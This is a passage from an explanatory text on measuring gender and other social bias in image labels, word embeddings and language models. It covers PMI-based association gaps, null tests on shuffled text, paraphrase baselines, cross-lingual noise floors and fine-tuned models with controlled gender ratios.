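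With thousands of rare labels, chance alone will produce some extreme scores. Suppose 10,000 labels have no connection with gender, and each occurs on nine images that show either a woman or a man. Since "man" is twice as common as "woman", each image has a one-in-three chance of showing a woman. About nine of the labels will still have eight women and one man. Their PMI gap is 2.77, which ranks them above B.

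### What the measures found in Open Images

Aka and colleagues tried ten association measures on Open Images, a public collection of millions of pictures with nearly 20,000 possible labels. The labels were produced by combining machine predictions with human checks, so this test involved some annotation. For each measure, they took the 100 labels with the largest gaps and looked at how many images had each label.

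| Measure | Images with the rarest top-100 label | Images with the most common top-100 label |
|---|---|---|
| PMI | 15 | 10,551 |
| Demographic parity | 6,104 | 785,045 |
| Sørensen–Dice | 2,906 | 562,445 |
| t-test | 960 | 562,445 |
| PMI divided by −log P(x, y) | 34 | 270,748 |
| PMI divided by −log P(y) | 35 | 562,445 |

The Sørensen–Dice coefficient measures how many images two labels share, relative to how many each has. The t-test row uses a score adapted from a standard significance test.

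PMI ranked rare labels highest, while demographic parity ranked common ones highest. The fifteen labels that demographic parity ranked as most skewed towards women included "Happiness", "Fashion" and "Skin", each on more than 100,000 images. PMI's fifteen included "Dido Flip", on 140 images, and "Treggings", on 126. Normalized PMI, in the version that divides by −log P(x, y), listed both "Dido Flip" and "Long Hair", which is on 56,832 images.

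PMI², a variant that squares P(x, y) inside the logarithm, shared only 7 of its top 100 labels with Sørensen–Dice. A developer with time to review 100 labels would therefore see an almost completely different set depending on which formula they used.

By contrast, PMI, PMI² and a third measure, the log-likelihood ratio, shared all of their top 100 labels. The three measures must rank the labels in the same order, because in each one the gap rises with the ratio of P(woman, y) to P(man, y), and nothing else in the formula varies between labels. Their agreement is therefore not independent support for any of them.

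The algebra also shows why squaring doesn't help with rare labels here. Role and Nadif found that PMI² can correct PMI's tendency to score rare pairs highly in rankings of single associations, because it raises the scores of frequent pairs. But an association gap is the difference between two scores, and squaring doesn't change how the gaps are ordered.

### Whether normalized PMI is the best choice

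Aka and colleagues concluded that normalized PMI works better than the other measures for finding bias without ground truth. They reasoned that a good measure should detect gender bias equally well in a common label such as "car" and a rare one such as "Nissan Maxima", and only the two normalized versions picked up labels across the whole range. This is useful to someone auditing a model, because a moderate skew in a common label can affect many more pictures than a strong skew in a rare one, which may be an accident.

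However, a measure that picks out both rare and common labels hasn't necessarily found the biased ones, since a hundred labels drawn at random would also include both. Aka and colleagues had no independent list of biased labels, so they couldn't count how many each measure had found or missed. They leave open how normalized PMI would compare with measures that use ground truth on an exhaustively labelled dataset.

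The coverage is also less even than the range suggests. For the version that divides by −log P(x, y), the top 100 labels occur on about 13,900 images on average, with a standard deviation of about 46,200, which suggests many fairly rare labels and a few very common ones. The upper end of the range, 270,748, is exactly the count an appendix gives for "Woman", so the most common label on the list may be the identity label itself. Among this version's fifteen labels most skewed towards women, seven named ones also appear on PMI's list, and only "Long Hair" appears on parity's list.

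Normalization also doesn't exclude scores based on a single image. Aka and colleagues explain that PMI ranks rare labels highly because a ratio can become very large when one of its counts is only one image. Yet the top 100 labels for both normalized versions also include at least one that occurs only once with one of the identity labels.

Role and Nadif found a weaker effect in text, where normalizing PMI only slightly reduced its preference for rare pairs. They ranked 70,922 pairs of words from the category names of French Wikipedia. Plain PMI scored "basidiomycota" (a division of fungi) and "champignon" (mushroom) at 13.66, and the much more frequent pair "chanson" (song) and "single" at 10.61. Normalizing brought the scores to 0.92 and 0.91, so the rarer pair still ranked higher. These are single associations, not gaps, so they don't contradict the Open Images result, but they suggest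 that the effect of normalization depends on the data and on what one is ranking.

Another way to deal with rare labels is to sort labels into groups by frequency and rank each group separately. Aka and colleagues reject this because developers would have to set a threshold for every group. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) instead sets a minimum count, considering only words that occur at least 3 times with a group word. Label B, with 4 "man" images, would pass that test. Both methods involve an arbitrary cut-off, but normalization also requires choosing between −log P(x, y) and −log P(y), and that choice decides whether A or B ranks higher.

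### When the classifier also predicts gender

Aka and colleagues present their method as a way to uncover biases that the model has learned, but a gap can also come from the pictures themselves. The count for "kitchen" and "woman" rises if the classifier adds "kitchen" too readily to pictures of women, if it adds "woman" too readily to pictures of kitchens, or if the collection contains more pictures of women in kitchens. In the last case, even a perfect classifier would show a gap.

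Suppose a collection has 10,000 pictures of women and 10,000 of men, with 500 of each taken in a kitchen, so gender and kitchens are unrelated. The classifier labels every kitchen correctly, but it labels 100 of the men in kitchens as women. It now predicts "kitchen" for 600 of 10,100 "woman" images and 400 of 9,900 "man" images, which gives a PMI gap of 0.39. The errors may well come from a stereotype, but they are errors about gender, and someone who read the gap as a tendency to predict kitchens in pictures of women would try to fix the wrong problem. Distinguishing errors about gender from errors about kitchens requires knowing who is in the pictures, and the method was meant to work without that information.

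Images can also have both identity labels. Many pictures show a man and a woman together, and the bag of words can't link an object to either of them. In *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025), a commercial labelling system even assigned both "Man" and "Woman", or both "Boy" and "Girl", to some images that showed only one person. Images with both labels add to both counts, which tends to hide a difference between them.

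It helps to use a separate program to identify gender and to have people check its work. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, did this for a collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. They trained a classifier to label perceived gender as male, female, "mixed" (if several people of different genders were visible) or "unclear", and applied it to almost 200 million detected people. Two human annotators then labelled a sample of 648 images. The classifier never labelled someone male when the annotators had chosen female, or the reverse. But it sometimes inferred a gender from clothing or other context when the person was mostly hidden and the annotators had chosen "unclear". This error could affect a bias score, since clothing is associated with gender.

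Girrbach and colleagues also tested whether such counts predict gender bias in trained models. For each of 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they selected images that had the word in their captions and showed only women or only men. They compared the share of women in these images with the gender bias of CLIP, a model that matches images with text and had been trained on the same collection. The correlation was between 0.75 and 0.84, depending on which photographs represented men and women in the test of CLIP. For Stable Diffusion, which generates images and was trained on similar data, the correlation was 0.80.

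These correlations are better evidence for counting than wide coverage is, because they connect the counts to a model's behaviour. The correlations for Stable Diffusion may be somewhat too high, because the program that labelled gender in its output was one of three whose shared judgements had trained the classifier for the collection, so some errors could appear in both sets of labels. The counts also leave much of the variation unexplained, between 29 and 43 per cent for CLIP. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that some of it comes from indirect links, in which a word picks up an association from other words that often occur with it.

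More recent work doesn't need a fixed list of labels. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, to list the objects in each picture in its own words and label each face as male or female. A search term's male association is the share of faces in its images that are labeled male. The prompt never mentions the search term, so the term can't influence the labels directly, although the clothes and objects in the picture still can.

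### Counting words in text

The same calculation works for text, with stretches of words in place of images. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, count how often a target word x occurs within a window around the female group words and around the male ones. Their bias score is:

bias(x) = log( P(x | female words) / P(x | male words) )

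P(x | female words) is the share of words near female group words that are x. The score is Aka and colleagues' PMI gap applied to words, and it has a more direct meaning than a difference between cosines. In English Wikipedia, "nurse" scored 1.3159, so it was about 3.73 times (e^1.3159) as likely to occur near a female group word as near a male one.

Counting also allows a simple significance test. When x makes up only a small share of the words in either context, the ratio is close to an odds ratio, a standard statistic with a known margin of error. If f is the number of times x occurs near the female words and m the number near the male words, the 95 per cent confidence interval is approximately:

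bias(x) ± 1.96 × √(1/f + 1/m)

If the interval excludes zero, the score differs significantly from no bias. For label B, with counts of 20 and 4, the formula gives an interval from 1.23 to 3.38, so B could be anywhere from about 3 to 29 times as likely on a "woman" image as on a "man" image. Normalized PMI lowers the scores of rare labels but doesn't show this uncertainty.

Valentini and colleagues compared their odds-ratio test with a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the group words between the female and male lists and checks how often the shuffled lists produce an equally large score. On the skip-gram scores of a set of occupations, the permutation test found only the two most female occupations significant, whereas the odds-ratio test found most occupations significant. They attribute the difference to the permutation test's low power with only eight words per list. The tests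 also differ in purpose, since the permutation test checks whether the result depends on which words stand for each gender, and the odds-ratio test checks whether it could come from chance variation in the counts.

The odds-ratio test treats every occurrence of a word as independent, but a single article about one nurse may contribute dozens, so the true margin of error is wider than the formula gives. In a large corpus, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. If a word occurs about 100,000 times near each list, a difference of 2 per cent is more than four times the standard error. A significant score also may not reflect an association in the text, because Valentini and colleagues (2023) found that the measure leans slightly male even on randomly shuffled words.

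On the workforce criterion, counting did about as well as embeddings. The correlation between an occupation's score and its share of women was 0.69 for PMI and 0.71 for both skip-gram and GloVe. PMI's correlation rose to 0.79 when Valentini and colleagues gave less weight to words with uncertain PMI scores. Embedding scores come without a margin of error, so they can't be weighted this way. For a list of names used by both men and women, the correlation with the share of women was 0.78 for PMI and 0.75 for the embeddings, and the same weighting lowered PMI's to 0.75.

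Words that never occur near one of the lists cause the same difficulty as a label with no "man" images, since the ratio becomes infinite or zero. The usual remedy is smoothing, which means adding a small constant to the counts. In their 2023 study, Valentini and colleagues set it to 0.01. The textbook appendix gives 0.1 to 3 as common values. For rare words, the choice matters a great deal. Suppose that a word occurs 3 times near the female words and never near the male ones, and that the two lists have the same number of neighbours overall. Its score is then about:

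| Constant added to each count | Bias score |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.71 |
| 0.1 | 3.43 |
| 1 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 0.69 |

All four scores come from the same three occurrences. Without ground truth, nobody can say which constant is right, although the choice makes almost no difference for common words. Valentini and colleagues avoid the rarest cases by ignoring words that occur fewer than 100 times in the corpus.

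Researchers also use PMI on text written by language models. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* applies it to a set of sentences that people wrote for a test of logical inference, and to versions of the set written by language models. In both, the words most associated with men concerned violence, work and physical activity. *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* (2021) applies PMI to words that models generate. For example, "pregnant" should have a high PMI with women, while in an unbiased world "intelligent" should have a PMI of about zero with every gender.

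Counting words captures only direct co-occurrence, which is its main weakness. Suppose nurses often appear near "mum" and "aunt" in a collection of letters, but rarely near any of the eight female group words. The PMI score would not reflect this association with women. An embedding still could, because the vectors for "mum" and "aunt" lie close to those for "she" and "woman". Valentini and colleagues recommend adding synonyms and other forms of the words to the lists, but this works only for words the researcher thinks of.

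A drawback of indirect associations is that when an embedding gives "nurse" a female score, a researcher can't tell whether "nurse" occurred near female words or only near other words that did. Rekabsaz and colleagues, cited by Valentini and colleagues, found that indirect links can create spurious similarities and that a measure restricted to direct links matched employment figures better. With PMI, a researcher who doubts the score for "nurse" can look up every sentence that contributed to it.

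## Testing measures where there is no bias to find

Nobody knows the correct bias score for "nurse" in Wikipedia, but researchers can construct a text or a comparison in which the correct score is zero. Running a measure on such a case is called a null test. If the result still shows bias, something other than bias is affecting the score, and it may also affect scores on real text.

Passing a null test proves much less than failing one. A program that returned 0 for every word would pass every null test but never detect bias. A measure that gives the correct result for one kind of case without bias may also fail on another.

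Chance also produces small scores where there is no effect, so a single run is rarely enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain scan that seemed to show activity in a dead fish, extends the permutation test to methods that explain neural networks, with randomised copies of the network in place of shuffled word lists. The p-value, which estimates how often chance would produce a result as strong as the real one, is:

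p = (1 + copies with a result at least as strong) / (1 + all copies)

If 2 of 99 randomised copies match the real result, p is 0.03.

*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) applied two standard bias measures, including the Word Embedding Association Test, to simulated data that contained no bias by design. The measures often suggested bias anyway.

### Shuffling Wikipedia

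Valentini and colleagues (2023) built a null test from real text after noticing an odd link between how common a word is and which gender it leans toward. In ready-made GloVe vectors, the roughly 3,000 most common words leaned male and rarer words leaned female. In skip-gram vectors trained on Google News, the 100 most common words leaned strongly male. They found similar patterns when they trained both kinds of embedding on the English Wikipedia of April 2021, which has about 1.7 billion words, and scored the 222,144 words that occur at least 100 times.

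Common words might really occur in more male contexts, perhaps through indirect links that are hard to trace, or the measure might depend on frequency itself. To find out, Valentini and colleagues randomly shuffled all the words in their Wikipedia corpus. "Nurse" still occurs exactly as often in the shuffled text, but its neighbours are random, so "she" is no more likely to appear near "nurse" than near "engineer". They made five shuffled versions and averaged each word's scores across them.

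| Measure | Words with more than about 10,000 occurrences | Rare words |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | Strongly male | Slightly male |
| GloVe | Strongly male | Female |
| PMI | Slightly male | Slightly male |

"Strongly" here refers to the effect size, the average score of a group of words divided by the standard deviation within the group. Only about 5 per cent of the vocabulary occurs more than 10,000 times, but these are the words readers meet most often.

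The PMI score does better because it compares shares. A word that makes up one in 10,000 words of the shuffled text should make up about one in 10,000 of the neighbours of both "he" and "she", however common the two pronouns are. The ratio of the two shares is then about 1 and its logarithm about 0. The small male skew that remained was about the same at all frequencies. Random variation in small counts could cause part of it, since the female words have fewer neighbours and so noisier counts, but that effect should fade for common words.

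The experiment shows that the embedding scores depend on frequency even when the text contains no associations, but not why. Valentini and colleagues propose that the scores pick up the difference in frequency between the male and female group words. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in their corpus and "she" 3.5 million times, and the eight male words together occur about three times as often as the eight female ones. Earlier research had found that embeddings encode how common a word is, so the vector for a common word such as "he" might lie closer to the vectors for other common words. But shuffling leaves the frequencies of "he" and "she" unchanged, so this experiment can't show what would happen if they were equal.

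Testing on shuffled text also doesn't show how large the error is for any particular word in the original text. Subtracting a word's shuffled score from its real one would remove the error only if the effects of frequency and context were additive. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026) uses shuffled text in this way to estimate how much of an embedding's overall structure comes from frequency and training settings, and it states the same assumption.

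### Changing only the frequency of "he"

The same group tested the proposed cause more directly in a companion study, *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022). They measured bias with one word for each gender, "she" and "he". They deleted random sentences containing "he" until it occurred about a million times, then 100,000, then 10,000. "She" became only slightly rarer. Because the deletions were random, the remaining sentences still used "he" in the same kinds of context, so a measure of context should have given roughly the same scores throughout.

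The scores of more than 4,000 words changed substantially, and in different ways for each algorithm. With skip-gram, common words became more female as "he" became rarer, while other words hardly changed. With FastText, a variant of skip-gram that also uses pieces of words, every group of words ended up with a female average. GloVe was affected most, with common words moving towards the more common pronoun and rare words towards the rarer one. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" had more female scores than "hostess", and "lioness" had a more male score than "wrestler".

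This is good evidence that the frequency of a group word can change a score's sign and the ranking of words. The effect also appeared for "african" against "european" and for "rich" against "poor". The mechanism remains partly unclear, because FastText did not show the expected pattern when the researchers made "she" rarer instead of "he", and they had no explanation.

Valentini and colleagues trained embeddings on shuffled text with 78 combinations of algorithm and hyperparameters, and similarity depended on word frequency in all of them. To address this, they suggest choosing group words with similar average frequencies, or duplicating documents until the two groups are balanced. Both are harder to do with eight words per group than with one.

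Frequency can also make a faulty measure look valid. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, trained embeddings on tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. For each area, they measured how much more closely "pleasant" words were associated with typically white names than with typically Black ones. The scores correlated at 0.23 with residents' average score on a psychological test of implicit racial bias. The relationship was almost as strong (0.22) after they accounted for poverty, education, population and region.

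It fell to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant when they accounted for how often Black names occurred in the tweets relative to white ones. Positive words tend to be common in English, and embeddings tend to place common words near one another, so Black names looked less "pleasant" wherever they were rare, which was mostly where few Black Americans lived. Even before this adjustment, three of the five outside measures had correlated with the scores in the wrong direction, so that areas with more racial resentment among white residents appeared less biased in their tweets.

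Van Loon and colleagues conclude that name frequency explains all five relationships. The evidence for this is weaker for residential segregation, where the coefficient was −0.12 both with the standard controls and with name frequency. But for implicit bias, their result shows that a bias score can agree with an outside criterion for a reason unrelated to bias in the text.

### Scores that cannot average zero

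A different fault comes from discarding the direction of a preference. Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, gave six models 12,000 items based on Reddit posts and asked them to choose between a stereotypical option and an alternative. Each model answered every item ten times. If it chose the stereotype X times, the score for the item is:

score = |X − 5| / 5

A five–five split scores 0, and ten identical choices score 1, whether the model chose the stereotype every time or never.

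Suppose a model has no preference and in effect flips a fair coin for each answer. There are 1,024 equally likely sequences of ten flips:

| Split, in either direction | Number of sequences | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 252 | 0 |
| 6–4 | 420 | 0.2 |
| 7–3 | 240 | 0.4 |
| 8–2 | 90 | 0.6 |
| 9–1 | 20 | 0.8 |
| 10–0 | 2 | 1 |

Multiplying each score by its number of sequences, adding up and dividing by 1,024 gives an expected score of 252/1,024, or about 0.246. The coin has a 75.4 per cent chance of scoring above zero on any one item. With more items, the average score gets closer to 0.246, not zero. More repetitions per item lower the expected score, to about 0.08 with 100 coin flips instead of ten, so scores based on different numbers of repetitions aren't comparable.

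Sun reports that all twelve averages for the three open-weight models (one per model and language) were above 0.246, while eleven of the twelve for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were below that value. A high average shows that a model repeats its choices, but not that it favours stereotypes, because consistently choosing against them would raise the score just as much.

If a model's ten answers to an item are independent, any preference raises the expected score, so the lowest possible expected score is 0.246. Claude 3 Opus averaged 0.17 for race in English over 1,000 items, which is much too low to be chance, so its answers to the same item were probably not independent. For example, a model that always picked option A would score 0 if the stereotype were option A in exactly half of the repetitions. Sun therefore warns against reading a score below the baseline as a preference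 against stereotypes, and recommends checking whether the repetitions depend on one another.

The same problem affects many scores that use absolute differences or the spread between groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied measures of how much a model's accuracy varies across groups. Random error makes the observed accuracies differ even when the true ones are equal, and these measures count that error as disparity. For the variance between groups, the excess has a simple form:

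expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

Suppose a classifier is 80 per cent accurate for each of 100 groups, with 50 people tested in each. The true variance in accuracy between groups is 0, but the observed variance will average 0.8 × 0.2 / 50, or 0.0032. That corresponds to a standard deviation of nearly 6 percentage points between groups that the classifier treats equally.

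Lum and colleagues subtract an estimate of the sampling variance. They resample the data many times to get a margin of error, and also subtract the random error that resampling adds. In simulations where the true accuracies were equal, the uncorrected 95 per cent intervals never contained the true value of zero, while the fully corrected ones contained it more than 99 per cent of the time. An alternative for a score like Sun's is to keep the sign and use (X − 5) / 5, which averages zero for a fair coin, but strong preferences in opposite directions then cancel out.

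### Edits that should not matter

Shuffling the words of a question would make it unreadable to a language model, so researchers need null cases that change the text less. A common bias test changes a patient's or applicant's gender and records how often the model's answer changes. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compared to What?* that this edit also changes the wording, and that models react to wording changes of any kind. In their test, swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed 14.9 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's answers, while only paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1 per cent.

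The paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the edit under study. For one medical question, paraphrases that altered 5 per cent of the text changed 6 per cent of answers, while those that altered 60 per cent changed 14 per cent. Yang and colleagues used paraphrases matched in this way to reanalyse a study that had reported sensitivity to gender and writing style in medical advice. Only 5 of 120 comparisons showed an effect beyond that of paraphrasing, and none of the five concerned gender.

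They also checked that their method could detect an effect. When they swapped the patient's gender and asked the smaller of their two models "Is this patient male?", 87 per cent of its answers changed, far more than after a paraphrase. Increasing the patient's age by a year had almost no effect on the answers, as expected.

Two edits can change the same number of answers but differ in what they show about bias. Suppose paraphrasing the prompt and switching the patient to female each change 15 answers in 100. If the paraphrases lead to more care as often as less, while the gender edit always leads to less, only the gender edit is evidence of bias. Yang and colleagues therefore also measured the direction of the changes. In 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds that Qwen3-32B assigned to "professor" by about 0.5. The share of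 changed answers exceeded the paraphrase baseline by only 0.7 percentage points, so the bias would have looked negligible by that measure alone.

Paraphrases are also an imperfect null case, because rewording a medical history can change how serious a symptom sounds, which raises the baseline and can hide a real effect. When a result doesn't exceed the baseline, Yang and colleagues therefore conclude only that they lack evidence of bias.

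Errors in the text can also push verdicts in one direction. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) added typos, informal spelling and broken punctuation to 3,822 responses and asked language models to judge whether each was biased. The errors changed verdicts from neutral to biased far more often than the reverse, by a factor of up to 120.

Null cases can also show that an apparently fair result is uninformative. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five recent models to rank four identical applications under names that suggested different races. The models ranked the applications as equal every time, but they also did this every time the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The ties therefore show nothing specific about how the models treat race.

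A check on whether the models recognised that they were being tested for bias had a similar flaw. Given a list of possible purposes, models identified 70 per cent of disguised bias tests as fairness tests, but they also identified 74 per cent of placebo versions that way, though these compared no demographic groups. The list apparently suggested the answer, since models mentioned fairness or bias only 2 per cent of the time when asked an open question instead.

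### A noise floor for comparing languages

Comparisons between languages need a baseline too. Researchers often translate an English test, find a lower stereotype score in the other language, and conclude that the model is less biased in that language. In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) asked how much the score would change if the language stayed the same. Kumar tested ten open models in eight languages on 362 English items and their machine translations. Of these items, 200 came from StereoSet, 125 came from BBQ (a benchmark of questions about ambiguous situations), and Kumar wrote the other 37.

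Each item has a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped continuation. If a and b are the average log-probabilities per token (a word or piece of a word) that the model gives to the two, the score is:

score = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

A score of 0.5 means no preference. With a = −2.0 and b = −2.2, the score is 0.55, a slight preference for the stereotype.

Kumar created a null case by translating the English items into German, Finnish or Japanese and then back into English, which changed the wording but mostly kept the meaning. The noise floor is the typical absolute difference between the original and reworded averages, which was about 0.008.

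Most of that comes from chance, for the same reason that Sun's coin flips average more than zero. When Kumar reworded a single item, its score changed by about 0.20 (one standard deviation). The average of 360 such changes will typically lie 0.20 × √(2 / (π × 360)), or about 0.008, from zero even if rewording has no overall effect. The floor also depends on the method. It was 0.002 for German, which often returned the original sentence unchanged, and 0.010 for Japanese.

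Kumar used a separate test to decide whether a drop was real. If translation had no effect, each item's score would be equally likely to rise or fall. The test therefore reverses the sign of each change at random, 20,000 times, and counts how often the average is as large as the observed one. With a correction for the number of tests, these were the results:

| Version | Average score | Drop from English | Models with a reliable drop | Correlation with English item scores |
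|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.528 | 0.007 | 0 of 10 | 0.31 |
| French | 0.519 | 0.017 | 1 of 10 | 0.32 |
| Chinese | 0.517 | 0.019 | 3 of 10 | 0.28 |
| Arabic | 0.516 | 0.020 | 5 of 10 | 0.18 |
| Korean | 0.510 | 0.026 | 5 of 10 | 0.13 |
| Swahili | 0.505 | 0.029 | 6 of 10 | 0.20 |
| Hindi | 0.506 | 0.030 | 8 of 10 | 0.20 |

The English average was 0.536. All ten models scored lower in each of the seven other languages than in English, and 28 of these 70 drops passed the test. None of the 30 comparisons between original and reworded English did. The 28 drops are not independent, because all ten models read the same translations and an odd translation could affect them all. When Kumar averaged over the models and compared translation with rewording item by item, the drop was clear for Hindi, Korean and Swahili, borderline for Arabic, Chinese and French, and absent for Spanish.

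A test that never detected anything would also have passed the 30 reworded comparisons. Kumar therefore took the reworded items, raised the scores of one model by a known amount, and ran the test again, 200 times for each amount. It detected a shift of 0.06 in 94 per cent of runs, 0.04 in 70 per cent and 0.02 in only 19 per cent. There were no false alarms in 34,800 tests on unshifted data. (An appendix describes these amounts as additions to the log-odds, but the detection rates fit shifts in the score itself.)

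Most of the observed drops, which range from 0.007 to 0.030, are thus small enough that the test would often miss a real effect of that size. The lack of a reliable drop in Spanish doesn't show that Spanish and English scores are the same. Drops that do pass the test are also likely to be overestimates, because a small effect passes mainly when chance makes it look larger. Kumar estimates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.02 would take about 850 items per language, even without correcting for multiple tests.

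Programming mistakes can also produce a false null result. In one widely used release of StereoSet, the label 0 marks the anti-stereotype, which is easy to mistake for the stereotype. When Kumar deliberately reversed these labels and assigned the BBQ answers by their order on the page, another easy mistake, none of the 70 drops was reliable any more, and the output showed no sign that the analysis was wrong.

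### Why a lower average does not show less bias

The drops in Hindi, Korean and Swahili are larger than rewording can explain, but they don't show that the models are less biased in those languages. For example, a model could score 0.65, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.35 on four English items, and 0.65, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.60 on their translations. Its average would fall from 0.55 to 0.50 because its preferences follow the English stereotypes less closely in translation, but those preferences would be just as strong.

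Kumar found a similar pattern in the real scores. An item's English score correlated at 0.48 with its score after rewording but only at 0.23 with its score after translation. The models chose the same continuation for 65 to 74 per cent of reworded items and 54 to 63 per cent of translated ones, while unrelated choices would agree about half the time. The average distance from 0.5 was 0.12 in English and between 0.11 and 0.16 in most other languages. It was lower in Hindi, at 0.08, but Hindi continuations are longer, which dilutes the effect of a single contrasting word. Some preferences did weaken, however. Among items with a clear stereotyped preference in English, translation made 32 per cent roughly neutral and reversed 23 per cent, while rewording made 16 per cent roughly neutral and reversed 15 per cent.

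Random error in the scores on the translated items could also have weakened their correlation with English. To check this, Kumar had another model reword some of the Hindi and Spanish items in the same language. The scores were quite stable, with correlations between the original and reworded items of 0.84 for Hindi and 0.82 for Spanish. However, the rewordings stayed close to the original and kept the contrasting words, which makes a high correlation more likely.

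Poor translation is a more obvious possible explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 judged that 69 per cent of the translations fully preserved the contrast between the two continuations. For those translations alone, the drop beyond rewording was 0.018, compared with 0.020 for all items, and the correlation with English rose only to 0.27. However, Claude is not a native speaker and may have missed subtler changes of meaning.

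In one item, an elderly woman setting up a smartphone either needs constant help or manages on her own. Aya-23-8B gave the stereotype a score of 0.83 in English, 0.88 in Chinese and 0.32 in Spanish. The model may associate old age with different things in each language, or the translation may have changed what the sentence suggests. Kumar's data don't show which explanation is right, because every model was given the same translation.

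## Testing measures on models given a known gender imbalance

Null tests can expose a measure that reports bias where there is none, but they can't show whether its scores rise when there is more bias. That requires several models whose bias differs in a known way. Such models could also help to settle conflicts between measures. *Unmasking the Mask* (Kaneko and Bollegala, 2021) tested the masked language model ALBERT on the 262 gender pairs of CrowS-Pairs. One formula scored the stereotyped sentence higher in 56.1 per cent of the pairs and another did so in 47.0 per cent, so ALBERT leaned towards the stereotypes by one measure and against them by the other.

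Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023) propose a way to choose between gender bias measures in *Comparing Intrinsic Gender Bias Evaluation Measures without using Human Annotated Examples*. They train models on different proportions of sentences about men and women, then check whether each measure's scores change with the proportions.

### Building the models

Kaneko and colleagues start with a list of ten female words, such as "she", "wife" and "girlfriend", and a list of eleven male ones. They search an unannotated corpus for sentences that contain words from one list but not the other, then cut the resulting female and male pools to 2 million sentences each. They do this once with news from 2021 and once with a collection of books.

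They then draw sentences at random from the two pools to make training sets of N sentences:

male sentences = r × N

female sentences = (1 − r) × N

The paper describes this step inconsistently. In the text, the r × N sentences come from the female pool, but in the formula they come from the male pool. The male share must be r, because the set for r = 0 contains only female sentences and the set for r = 1 contains only male ones.

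Finally, Kaneko and colleagues fine-tune BERT and ALBERT on these sets, meaning they continue training the models on the new sentences. By varying r from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, they get 11 "bias-controlled" versions of each model from each corpus, without anyone having to label sentences at any step.

To check that the fine-tuning had worked, they gave the models sentences such as "___ is a writer", using only occupations without a gender stereotype, and averaged the probabilities of "he" and "she". The original BERT gave "he" 0.48 and "she" 0.28, and the original ALBERT gave them 0.64 and 0.22. After fine-tuning on news with r = 0.5, both pronouns were close to 0.5. The probability of "he" rose with r, which shows that the mixtures control how readily a model predicts each pronoun. Near the extremes, the models exaggerated the imbalance in their training sentences.

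### Five measures and their correlations with r

All five measures that Kaneko and colleagues compared use a masked model's probabilities. For the pair "She is a nurse" and "He is a nurse", they work as follows:

| Measure | What the model has to predict |
|---|---|
| Template score | "She" and "he" in "___ is a nurse", relative to "___ is a ___" |
| StereoSet score | The gender word, with the shared words visible |
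| CrowS-Pairs score | Each shared word in turn, with all the other words visible |
| AUL (All Unmasked Likelihood) | Every word, with the whole sentence visible |
| AULA | The same as AUL, with more weight on important words |

The template score is the log-probability bias score, which Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*. The other four are sentence-pair measures, which count how often the stereotyped sentence scores higher.

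Kaneko and Bollegala designed AUL and AULA because hiding words removes information the model needs. Even when a word isn't hidden, the model doesn't predict it with certainty, because it works from a compressed representation of the sentence. AULA weights each word by the model's attention, which determines how much the model uses that word when processing the sentence.

The first four rows of the table give each measure's correlation with r, and the last two give figures from an older test that used human annotations:

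| Model and test | Template score | StereoSet score | CrowS-Pairs score | AUL | AULA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, news | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| BERT, books | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| ALBERT, news | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| ALBERT, books | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| BERT, human test | – | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| ALBERT, human test | – | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

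Kaneko and Bollegala's human test uses six annotators' judgments of whether each CrowS-Pairs pair expressed a bias. It checks whether a measure can separate the pairs that more than three annotators called biased from the rest. The result is the probability that a randomly chosen pair from the biased group scores higher than one from the other group. Only the order of the measures can be compared with the correlation results, because chance would give 0.5 here but 0 for a correlation. AULA's 0.71 on this test is therefore not better than its correlation of 0.42.

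For BERT, the measures rank in the same order in the human test as with either corpus. For ALBERT, the StereoSet score is higher than the CrowS-Pairs score in the human test, lower with the news corpus, and tied with it on the book corpus. Kaneko and colleagues conclude that their method ranks the measures almost as human annotation does, without the cost of annotators.

### How far the ranking can be trusted

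If each correlation is based on 11 models, it has to exceed about 0.60 to differ significantly from zero at the 5 per cent level. Only AULA's 0.60 for ALBERT and news comes close. BERT's highest correlation, 0.42, has a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.24 to 0.81. One could defend a one-sided test, since Kaneko and colleagues predict the direction of the relationship, and this would lower the threshold to 0.52, which AUL and AULA exceed for ALBERT and news. The thresholds and interval given here are calculated from standard formulas and are not results from the paper.

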